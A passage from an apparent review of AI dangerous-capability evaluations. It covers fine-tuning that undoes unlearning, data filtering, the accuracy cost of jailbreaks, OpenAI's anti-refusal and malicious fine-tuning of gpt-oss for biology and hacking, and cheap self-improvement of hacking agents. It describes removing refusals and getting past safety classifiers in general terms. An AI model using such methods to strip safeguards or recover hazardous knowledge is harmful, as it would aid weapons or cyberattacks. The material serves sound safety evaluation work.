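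On the original model, which had no suppressed knowledge to recover, the best prompt added 5 points and the best change to the model added 1. Fine-tuning had a large advantage only on models whose knowledge had been suppressed. These results don't show that a short round of fine-tuning beats a good prompt on an ordinary model.

### How little training undid the removal

Che and colleagues report that 16 or fewer training steps could reverse unlearning, although they also list some runs of 25 and 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 short passages raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points.

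Those 64 passages came from a collection of biology papers chosen to exclude hazardous material. They can hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

An adversary with the weights would therefore need neither dangerous documents nor much computing power. The prompt searches took more computation than fine-tuning. The most demanding search needed thousands of passes through the model, compared with a few dozen at most for fine-tuning.

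### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues argue that modifying a model can help its developer anticipate prompts that attackers have yet to discover, even if the model stays on the developer's servers and attackers can't fine-tune it. They tested whether the effects of such changes predict how well unseen prompts will work, and whether they set an upper bound on how well those prompts will work.

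There is moderate evidence that the effects of changing a model help predict the effects of prompt attacks. When milder changes, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, recovered more knowledge from a model, prompts also tended to recover more. The researchers then used a few attacks to forecast how well the most successful prompt attack would work. Including changes to the model among those attacks raised the correlation between forecast and result from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison. Including them did not improve forecasts for the average prompt attack.

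There is better evidence that fine-tuning puts an upper bound on how well prompt attacks do. The more successful of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The bound is a useful rule of thumb but not a strict limit, since the private attack beat fine-tuning on the other five. The 65 models are also not independent cases, since most are snapshots from the same eight training runs and all descend from one small model.

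The rule does not carry over well to other tests either. A model's response to tampering on WMDP-Bio predicted only weakly how well it would do on the Institute's own biology questions.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models, measuring compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on all eight models trained to refuse, but not on the ninth, a helpful-only model with little refusal left to remove. Fine-tuning also did not generally beat a private jailbreak from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Since a good enough jailbreak can match fine-tuning at overcoming refusals, the case for fine-tuning depends more on knowledge that prompts fail to reach.

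### Knowledge the model never had

If unlearning only hides knowledge, developers might do better to keep it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text, with and without a filter for weapons-related biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which was 8 to 9% of documents. The model trained with this filter did almost as well as the unfiltered model on four tests of general ability, averaging 55.5% compared with 56.1%.

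A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. The first drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The unfiltered model scored 43.0% on the first and 36.3% on the second, and the strictly filtered model scored 35.4% and 24.4%.

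The 46% figure also affects how much we can conclude from Che and colleagues' results. The best prompt attack on any unlearned model in the table reached 39%, a score a model could achieve by learning something about the format without learning any biology. Fine-tuning raised seven of the eight models to between 57% and 71%, which learning the format alone can't explain.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for roughly 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the dangerous subject, more than 700 times as much text as in any of Che and colleagues' runs. The filtered models still resisted this training, and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text had no effect on them. But an unfiltered model protected with circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) quickly lost its protection, even when the training text had nothing to do with biology.

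The elicitation gap is large for an unlearned model, whose low score badly understates what someone with the weights could get from it. The gap is much smaller for a filtered model, at least when the adversary can do only a modest amount of training.

These models were weak, though. Before the attack, the unfiltered one scored only 8 to 12 points higher than the strictly filtered one, so the experiment measured resistance over a narrow range. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for an adversary who has already set up the training. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The WMDP papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material might be harder to get.

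### Supplying the missing text

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering. However, no combination held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the questions.

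This is limited evidence about danger, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, and a model could answer them by reading carefully. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could also read it without the model's help. A fairer test would measure whether the model could combine many papers into a plan that the reader could not have made alone.

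A helpful-only test without documents or a search tool would measure only the knowledge a filtered model retained from training, while an adversary could also give it reference material. The elicitation gap would then come from material missing from the prompt, and neither anti-refusal training nor a better jailbreak would reveal it.

### Whether slow recovery proves absence

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the speed at which fine-tuning restores knowledge does not show whether that knowledge was hidden or absent. They took the models that O'Brien and colleagues released and rescaled some of the weights in a way that leaves a model's answers unchanged but alters how quickly it learns. They then fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on part of WMDP-Bio. The table gives the average per cent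 correct over three runs.

| Model | Questions used for training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rescaling closed the whole gap on the training questions, and slowing down the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker can choose the scaling.

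That claim goes further than the results support. A model can memorise the questions it trains on, so the held-back questions are a better measure of knowledge, and on those the rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind. Three runs with a spread of about 5 points are too few to tell whether that difference is real. The attack was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' and used questions instead of papers. Still, it shows that an adversary can shorten the recovery with almost no effort, which the earlier experiment did not account for.

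Their mathematics treats stored information separately from the speed of recovery. In one example, the model is a single number that starts at 0 and should learn a label, either +1 or −1. Suppose, with invented values, that one training step moves the number a tenth of the way to the right label, and that 20 later steps on harmless examples each move it a tenth of the way back to 0. It ends up about 0.012 from 0. In practice the model behaves as if it had never seen the label, but the number's sign still shows which label it was trained on.

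Retraining at the same rate takes 22 steps to get within 0.1 of the label, as many as a model that starts at 0 would need, so the information still in the model doesn't speed up retraining. Rosati and colleagues also construct the opposite case, a model that contains no information about the answers and learns them in one step.

Fine-tuning results are therefore better evidence of how much effort it takes to recover the knowledge than of where the knowledge was. A human adversary cares mainly about that effort. But the single fine-tuning step on harmless papers in Che and colleagues' study points to hidden knowledge, however fast the recovery was, because the passages didn't contain the knowledge that the model recovered.

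Later measurements of how much fine-tuning text it takes to restore removed knowledge vary considerably. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that unlearning became easier to undo relative to filtering as models grew. In 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing a filter that removes individual tokens took 13 times as much text as undoing unlearning. Undoing a filter that removes whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' did, took only 1.5 times as much. The fine-tuning used ordinary medical text, not weapons-related biology. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while the model was learning everything else. At one billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. Even so, an adversary could recover the knowledge with enough fine-tuning.

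### What a jailbreak costs

A jailbroken model may give a worse answer than it is capable of. To measure the loss, researchers need to know how well the model would have done if it had never refused, which is hard to establish for a question about making a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

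The researchers made models refuse biology or mathematics questions in three ways. They told some Llama 3.1 models in the system prompt to refuse, and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention weapons, drugs and similar subjects, so that the model's own safeguards would lead it to refuse. Because odd wording could itself cause mistakes, they also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and compared the jailbroken answers with the answers to those.

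The "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) ÷ accuracy without refusals

It counts only the questions that the model answers, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks. In the most damaging one, another language model rewrote the request until the target model complied. In one comparison, this attack cut accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, which would take the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from about 94% correct to about 8%. The largest loss in the study was 92%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26%.

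Three methods reduced accuracy only slightly: adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt, filling the prompt with examples of compliance, and fine-tuning. Their success shows that the knowledge was intact and that the other jailbreaks had damaged the answers. However, the prompt full of examples got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. At that rate, a model that would normally get 79 of 100 questions right would get at most about 16 right on the first attempt, even with no loss of accuracy on the questions it answered.

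The fine-tuning in this study used ordinary questions and answers from the refused subject, so it was partly task training. The small drop in scores it caused is therefore weak evidence of what anti-refusal training on unrelated requests does, and that kind of training lowered most of Cedar's and Oak's scores.

### Newer models lose less

In 2025, jailbreaks reduced larger models' accuracy about as much as smaller ones'. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones lost clearly less. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of questions, mostly about biology, and for each jailbreak tried ten ways of asking and kept the best. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%.

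| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP-Bio | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| Virology | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Planning DNA cloning | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

The two studies used different attacks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and a weak model often fails because it can't decode the question. More capable models can decode it, so they lose less performance. The attacks that reduced performance most in 2025 rewrote the request instead, and greater ability may help less with those.

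Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The jailbreak that best combined evading the classifiers with preserving accuracy is an automated search for text that the classifiers let through. It got past them at least 92% of the time on 25 harmful biology prompts, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy on the ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. They tested only one company's models and measured accuracy on harmless questions, so the result may not hold for other models or for harmful questions.

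Longer tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary trial, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 scored 58.6% on open-ended agentic biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks lowered that score by 40% on average, to about 35%. The model had little need of a jailbreak, so the loss came mainly from the difficulty of working under one. Part of the loss may also reflect clumsy adaptation, since the researchers had to convert jailbreaks designed for single questions. An attacker with more time might do better.

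A helpful-only score is therefore becoming a fair estimate of what someone with only chat access can get from a strong model on short questions with a good jailbreak, though it may still be too high for long tasks. Neither study can show how much the score understates what someone who can train the model could get, because both measure how far performance drops below the model's ordinary score.

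## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if someone trained it for harm. Their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, includes both removing the model's refusals and training it to be as capable as possible in one dangerous field. They applied it to biology and hacking.

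Developers of other recent open models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead measured gpt-oss with its refusals, without them, and after training in the dangerous field. The difference between the last two results directly estimates how much task-specific fine-tuning adds to a helpful-only test, and for gpt-oss it was small.

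### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect training data about the dangerous field, and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so the release would matter to them. These assumptions fix the budget B introduced earlier.

The researchers simulated an attacker using OpenAI's most effective internal RL methods, which the company also uses to train its own reasoning models. Few outsiders could match those methods, and the researchers note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. The test may therefore overstate what most attackers could do.

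The threshold OpenAI cared about was "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A wealthy, skilled attacker could create this risk by training the model and then passing it on to novices. However, the main tests measure the quality of the model's own answers, not what a novice could do with them.

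OpenAI also tracks whether a model can speed up AI research, including its own improvement. In this area, Wallace and colleagues tested only the released and helpful-only versions of gpt-oss, with no task-specific fine-tuning. They judged the model to be far below the High threshold, and they expected the elicitation gap to be small because gpt-oss had already trained on many software and research problems. Stopping at a helpful-only test was reasonable here, because they had grounds to expect little from more training and the model was far enough below the threshold to leave a wide margin if they were wrong.

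### Removing refusals and training for one field

OpenAI trained the model not to refuse through a further round of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and after mild adjustment of the settings the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as the GPQA science questions. The UK AI Security Institute later had less success with its models Cedar and Oak, whose scores mostly fell during anti-refusal training. The Institute trained on example answers while OpenAI used RL, but the models also differed, so the results don't show which method is better.

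The second kind of training was RL aimed at a single field, which produced one model for biology and another for hacking. The biology model could search the web during training and testing. It trained on published and in-house biology questions, browsing tasks, synthetic exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and the anti-refusal data. The researchers added the protocol exercises because, in early trials, the model fell furthest short of human experts at debugging protocols. The anti-refusal data went into the same run as the biology data, so the helpful-only version is a separate model made for comparison, not an intermediate stage of the biology training.

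OpenAI trained the hacking model on capture-the-flag challenges, the same kind of task used in the Institute's hacking test. The model had a command line with common security tools and a web browser that blocked sites containing solutions.

### Biology

The researchers ran four main biology tests. Two of them target tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down. The table compares the fully trained model with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High.

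| Test | Type of answer | Human experts | Fully trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Free response, marked against a rubric | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (the experts' most common answer) | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Short answer | 42% (median), 54% (80th percentile) | Below both expert scores, below o3 |
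| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts, below o3 |

The long-form questions show most clearly why testers need a helpful-only model. The released version scored zero because it always refused, but the version trained from it passed the experts' score during the RL run. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) adds that all the helpful-only versions seemed able to put together information on every stage the questions covered. They evidently needed no biology training beyond what the released model had received.

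The comparison with experts is weaker evidence of the model's ability than the scores suggest. A language model marked the answers, so the experts' 20% is approximate, even though OpenAI checked the marker's agreement with a biosecurity specialist. The experts may also have scored low because the rubric requires more than a person would normally write down, which would favour a model that writes long answers.

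gpt-oss seldom refused questions on the other three tests because their content is fairly harmless, so there were few refusals for anti-refusal training to remove. ProtocolQA introduces a serious error into each of a set of published laboratory protocols, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. Its human scores come from 19 scientists with doctorates. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but it uses 52 protocols that specialists had carried out themselves and that are unavailable online, and it compares models with 12 experts. A model that scores about 36% on 52 questions has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so this test can detect only large differences.

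The model card also ranks o3 first on the tacit-knowledge test, where Wallace and colleagues found the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead. They tested a near-final version of the model, while the card reports results for the version OpenAI released. A one-point difference is too small to matter.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more sets of questions with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these. But according to the model card, SecureBio found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 in a wider assessment that included longer design tasks and attempts by people to misuse the model.

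### What produced the gain in biology

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. Only the long-form questions drew many refusals, so most of any gain on the other three tests presumably came from browsing.

A model's browsing ability depends partly on its scaffold and partly on its training. Anyone can attach a browser to a model without changing its weights, and the released gpt-oss already knew how to use one. The RL run then trained it to search better. The researchers credit browsing as a whole and don't separate the benefit of having a browser from the benefit of the extra training. If most of the benefit came from having the browser, an attacker could get close to the fully trained model's scores without spending millions of dollars, by connecting the web to one of the "uncensored" versions of open models that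 people have already published.

The attempt to improve protocol debugging is the study's best test of task-specific fine-tuning. The researchers identified debugging as the model's weakest skill, built training exercises for it and rewarded the model for doing them well, but it still fell short of the experts. The model may have lacked the necessary knowledge. The artificial exercises may also have been at fault, because o3 made them by inserting errors into protocols from the internet, and those errors may not resemble the ones that spoil real experiments. Unlike that of a password-locked model, gpt-oss's maximum ability is unknown, which makes it harder to decide between these explanations.

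More computation at test time didn't raise scores either. The researchers had the model answer multiple-choice questions many times and took its most common answer. This voting helps when the correct answer is the model's most frequent one, even if single attempts often miss it, so the flat scores suggest that the model tended to repeat the same mistakes.

They also tested whether an attacker could gain by restoring biology text that OpenAI had kept out of the pre-training data. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous documents and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to gpt-oss and to o4-mini, a closed model trained without this cut. The two models had similar general ability and did about equally well in biology, so the cut had made little difference, and an attacker may gain little by adding ordinary biology text back.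 The comparison is weaker evidence about the hazardous documents, and in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering out weapons-related text did lower scores on that subject.

### Hacking

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 challenges from high-school and college competitions and from an uncategorised set, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. Training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the error bars. In the model card, the trained model scores 3 points below o3.

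Wallace and colleagues call their error bars 95% intervals, but a footnote defines them as running from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would make them 90% intervals. True 95% intervals would usually be wider, so the small rise is even weaker evidence of improvement than it appears.

The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack requires several linked steps. They rated four as easy and one as medium difficulty. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided. The paper implies some success when the models received hints, but the model card says they failed even then. Either way, the results support the claim that gpt-oss couldn't carry out such an attack by itself. They can't show how much the training helped, because a model can improve considerably and still score zero on a hard test.

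The researchers explain the small gain in hacking by contrast with biology, where most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Neither change helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Most of the model's failures came from weak general skills as an agent. It misjudged how long commands would take, made errors in using its tools, guessed answers too early and dropped promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that a few hundred more hacking challenges didn't correct these habits.

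OpenAI tried three other ways to raise the score, and none added more than 4 points. The first was supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger internal model. The second was the same fine-tuning after gpt-oss had reworded those attempts in its own style, to reduce the mismatch between the two models. Neither version helped. The third had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and choose the best.

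SFT did not help gpt-oss, whereas the UK AI Security Institute found that Oak gained 36 points on a hacking test from one transcript. A good example had much less to restore in gpt-oss because no one had suppressed its hacking skills, while Oak had a withheld skill to recover.

The third approach was to let the model keep trying. To estimate how many attempts an attacker would need, the researchers fitted this curve to their results:

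percentage solved within k attempts = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. When α is lower, the model keeps making the same mistakes, so each new attempt adds less. For example, if p were 10%, the model would need 14 tries to solve 75% of the challenges with independent attempts, but about 170 with an α of 0.5.

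The curve predicts that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. The model card reports 16 attempts per challenge, so if the curve is based on a similar number, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. Wallace and colleagues think a wealthy attacker could make this many attempts when searching published code for flaws, because nobody is watching. Hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

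### How far this counts against task-specific fine-tuning

The gpt-oss results weaken the claim that training on an adversary's own task generally adds a lot to a helpful-only test. A developer who tested the helpful-only version with a good browser would probably have reached nearly the same conclusions about biology. For hacking, even testing the released model would have been enough. Wallace and colleagues had a large budget, expert data and OpenAI's own training methods, so they were better placed than most attackers to find a large gap if there was one.

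The password-locked and unlearned models gained much more from fine-tuning than gpt-oss did because researchers had suppressed skills those models already had. Apart from its refusals, gpt-oss had no comparable suppression. OpenAI had also trained it with extensive RL on a wide range of tasks, and Wallace and colleagues expected further RL to bring only targeted improvements. Che and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an ordinary Llama model, where changing the model helped no more than a good prompt did. How much a helpful-only test understates a model's ability seems to depend heavily on how much of that ability earlier training has already brought out.

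Developers still need to do task-specific fine-tuning, even when they don't suspect hidden skills. OpenAI had reasons to expect small gains, but it learned how small they were only by doing the training. Results from other fields and models are less reassuring. In hazardous chemistry, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* reports that fine-tuning open models recovered about 40% of the gap between them and an unrestricted frontier model. Other researchers have obtained larger gains on hacking tests with cheaper methods, so the small gain in hacking may be due more to this model and method than to a general limit.

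### A helpful-only model as an upper bound

Wallace and colleagues also used a helpful-only model to estimate the danger from a closed model. An attacker can't download o3 and retrain it, so they have to find a jailbreak or split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. The researchers tested a helpful-only version of o3 on biology instead of searching for the best jailbreak, and treated its score as an upper bound on what either method could achieve. They used the ordinary o3 for the hacking tests because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

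A helpful-only score is a lower bound for an open model but can be an upper bound for a closed one, because an attacker limited to a chat window can at best get answers as good as the helpful-only model's. The upper bound fails if the attacker steals the weights, gets access to fine-tuning or builds a better scaffold than the testers did. For short questions, it should also be fairly close to what an attacker can actually get from a strong model, since Zhu and colleagues found that good jailbreaks reduce these models' accuracy only slightly.

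The comparison with o3 supports the claim that gpt-oss is below the High level, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests. The argument holds even though o3 had no malicious fine-tuning, because it relies on how the tested version of o3 performed, not on how capable o3 could have become. If training on similar questions raised gpt-oss's scores by more than its practical ability, the scores would overstate its danger.

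The comparison with helpful-only o3 is less cautious for judging what the release gives attackers that they didn't already have, because outsiders can't use that version of o3. If real jailbreaks get much less out of o3, its helpful-only score exaggerates what attackers can already do, and the comparison understates how much a freely available model adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50, helpful-only o3 scores 60, and the best jailbreak of o3 scores 30. The fine-tuned model seems to add nothing compared with helpful-only o3, but it would give a real attacker 20 more points.

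The comparison with other open models avoids this problem. Wallace and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but not by much:

- It was about equal to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge.
- On ProtocolQA it did slightly better than DeepSeek's model.
- Its score on the long-form questions was within the noise of all three.
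- On TroubleshootingBench it was clearly better than all of them, and so was gpt-oss before the malicious fine-tuning.
- On SecureBio's four sets of questions, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

These comparisons favour gpt-oss. The researchers didn't fine-tune the other open models for harm or give them the same tools. According to OpenAI's web version of the model card, the testers used jailbreak prompts to get past those models' refusals, which can make answers worse. With equal treatment, the other models would probably have scored higher, and the release of gpt-oss would have added even less. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance what open models could do.

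That conclusion depends on which models other companies had released by August 2025. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still running its tests, and they made the gpt-oss release look less significant. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases could bring open models to High without any single release appearing significant. They therefore recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase from each release.

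Testers still use helpful-only versions of closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers tests of two versions of that OpenAI model, the one intended for launch and a "railfree", or helpful-only, one. The railfree score is more useful as an upper bound on what jailbreaking could achieve than as an estimate of what a thief with the weights could achieve.

### How the training may have fallen short

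Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were fairly small and covered some skills much better than others. The hacking set had many cryptography challenges but no examples of unknown flaws in real software, which are among the most valuable to an attacker.

OpenAI's scaffolds were also basic. The model worked alone with a browser or a command line, while other researchers have got better results by having a main agent track the work and delegate parts of it to other agents. Using specialised security software or combining gpt-oss with other models might also have helped. An attacker could add any of these to a fine-tuned or helpful-only model without further training. The model card therefore describes its hacking scores as likely lower bounds.

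The last reason is that many harmful capabilities depend on bringing together facts about the world, and RL mostly improves how a model uses the facts it already has. Further pre-training, perhaps on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might add more than RL could. The comparison with o4-mini doesn't rule this out because it mainly tested the effect of halving the ordinary biology data.

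Wallace and colleagues used more skill and better methods than most attackers have, so some errors may make their estimate too high while others make it too low. But their result is an estimate of C(B) at the time of release, and later scaffolds and training data will tend to raise the true value.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

Outside scrutiny was especially valuable because OpenAI wanted to release the model, and a low result made that easier. OpenAI asked three reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They saw an early draft, details of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and they could question the researchers.

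METR (2025) describes its review as deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and that concerned elicitation or additional tests relevant to catastrophic risk. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its account before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison with the unpublished draft.

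METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model that did well on it would have been much harder to describe as below High. METR asked OpenAI to train the model on material more like that test, and OpenAI added the synthetic exercises in finding protocol errors. METR also asked OpenAI to check the test, since an earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

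Another urgent request was to distinguish failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing results for the version with only anti-refusal training, which gave readers much more evidence about which kind of training mattered.

METR judged that OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth. METR says that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations overall, but METR's breakdown adds up to eight. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent.

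OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to run every test with a scaffold that generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this in some experiments and expected little gain from extending it to the rest. That may be right, since the gains in those experiments were small, but it remains untested on the other evaluations.

Another reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it imperfectly represents real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept it, saying it measured something the other tests missed. Keeping it seems safer, because models often outscored the experts on the other tests.

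The last proposal was to measure how well an attacker could do with a closed and an open model together, using the open one wherever the closed one refuses. This is arguably the most realistic threat, because an attacker doesn't have to choose between them. A stronger closed model could handle the harmless-looking parts of a project, and gpt-oss the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is correct, but it is also a weakness of the tests, because questions that a safeguarded model will answer can't measure how much an attacker gains from a model that doesn't refuse.

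METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but without the thresholds they can't tell how far either model was from High capability, or whether an elicitation gap of, say, 5 points would have changed the decision to release.

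The threat model also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and METR wasn't asked to consider them. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss on a large scale for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. Someone with little money or skill could then misuse a model much more capable in biology than the one OpenAI tested, without doing any training.

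## Improving a hacking agent on a small compute budget

The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study could spend millions of dollars. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) estimated what an attacker could gain from less than $36 of compute.

A hacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked. A stolen password either opens the account or doesn't, and in a capture-the-flag challenge a program checks the hidden text. Wei and colleagues argue that an attacker can therefore keep improving an agent by using its own successes and failures, without help from an expert or a stronger model. A test of one fixed agent, which is one member of R(B) in the earlier notation, measures only the version the attacker starts with. They want testers to measure how the best reachable score rises as the compute budget grows.

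They consider five kinds of improvement:

- The agent attempts the same challenge many times.
- Each attempt lasts for more rounds, in which the model gives a command and reads the result.
- After a failure, the model reads the record of its attempt and writes advice to add to the next prompt.
- The attacker fine-tunes the model on the agent's own successful attempts, which is called self-training.
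- The model redesigns its own workflow, the program loop that decides how it uses its tools.

### Whether a failed attempt leaves traces

Wei and colleagues call an environment stateful when a failed attempt changes the target, for example by setting off an alarm or locking an account. They assume that the attacker then gets only one chance. In a non-stateful environment, such as a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, the attacker loses only computing time when an attempt fails.

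They use a different score for each case. With one chance, what matters is the share of challenges the agent solves on a single attempt, called pass@1. With many chances, it is pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent solved a challenge in c of n recorded runs, the estimate for that challenge is

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) ÷ (n choose k)

For example, an agent that succeeded in 3 of 12 runs has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of about 75%.

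An attacker with only one chance has to improve the agent entirely beforehand, on practice targets. If the attacker can start again, they can also retry and revise the prompt on the real target, and these were the most productive methods.

### What eight GPU-hours bought

Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba, on InterCode CTF. They dropped ten faulty challenges and split the other 90 by difficulty, with 54 for development and 36 for the final test.

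The unimproved agent had 20 rounds per attempt and a pass@1 of 58%. Eight hours on one H100 processor raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, or at least 23 percentage points, to a little over 81%. The agent reached 81% after ten rounds of prompt revision.

The headline figure also compares one attempt with many. The table shows the methods separately, using the average numbers of failures from the paper's appendix. The costs are rough calculations from the paper's compute estimates, and a dash means the paper gives too little information to calculate one.

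| Change to the agent | Attempts per challenge | Solved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 55% | 0.2 |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 58% | – |
| Fine-tuned on its own successes | 1 | 53% | 7.1 |
| Workflow redesigned twice | 1 | 63% | 5.5 |
| None | 10 | 81% | 2.4 |
| Prompt revised after each failure | 10 | 81% | 5.3 |

(The unchanged agent scores 55% here instead of 58%, probably because the two figures come from different sets of runs.)

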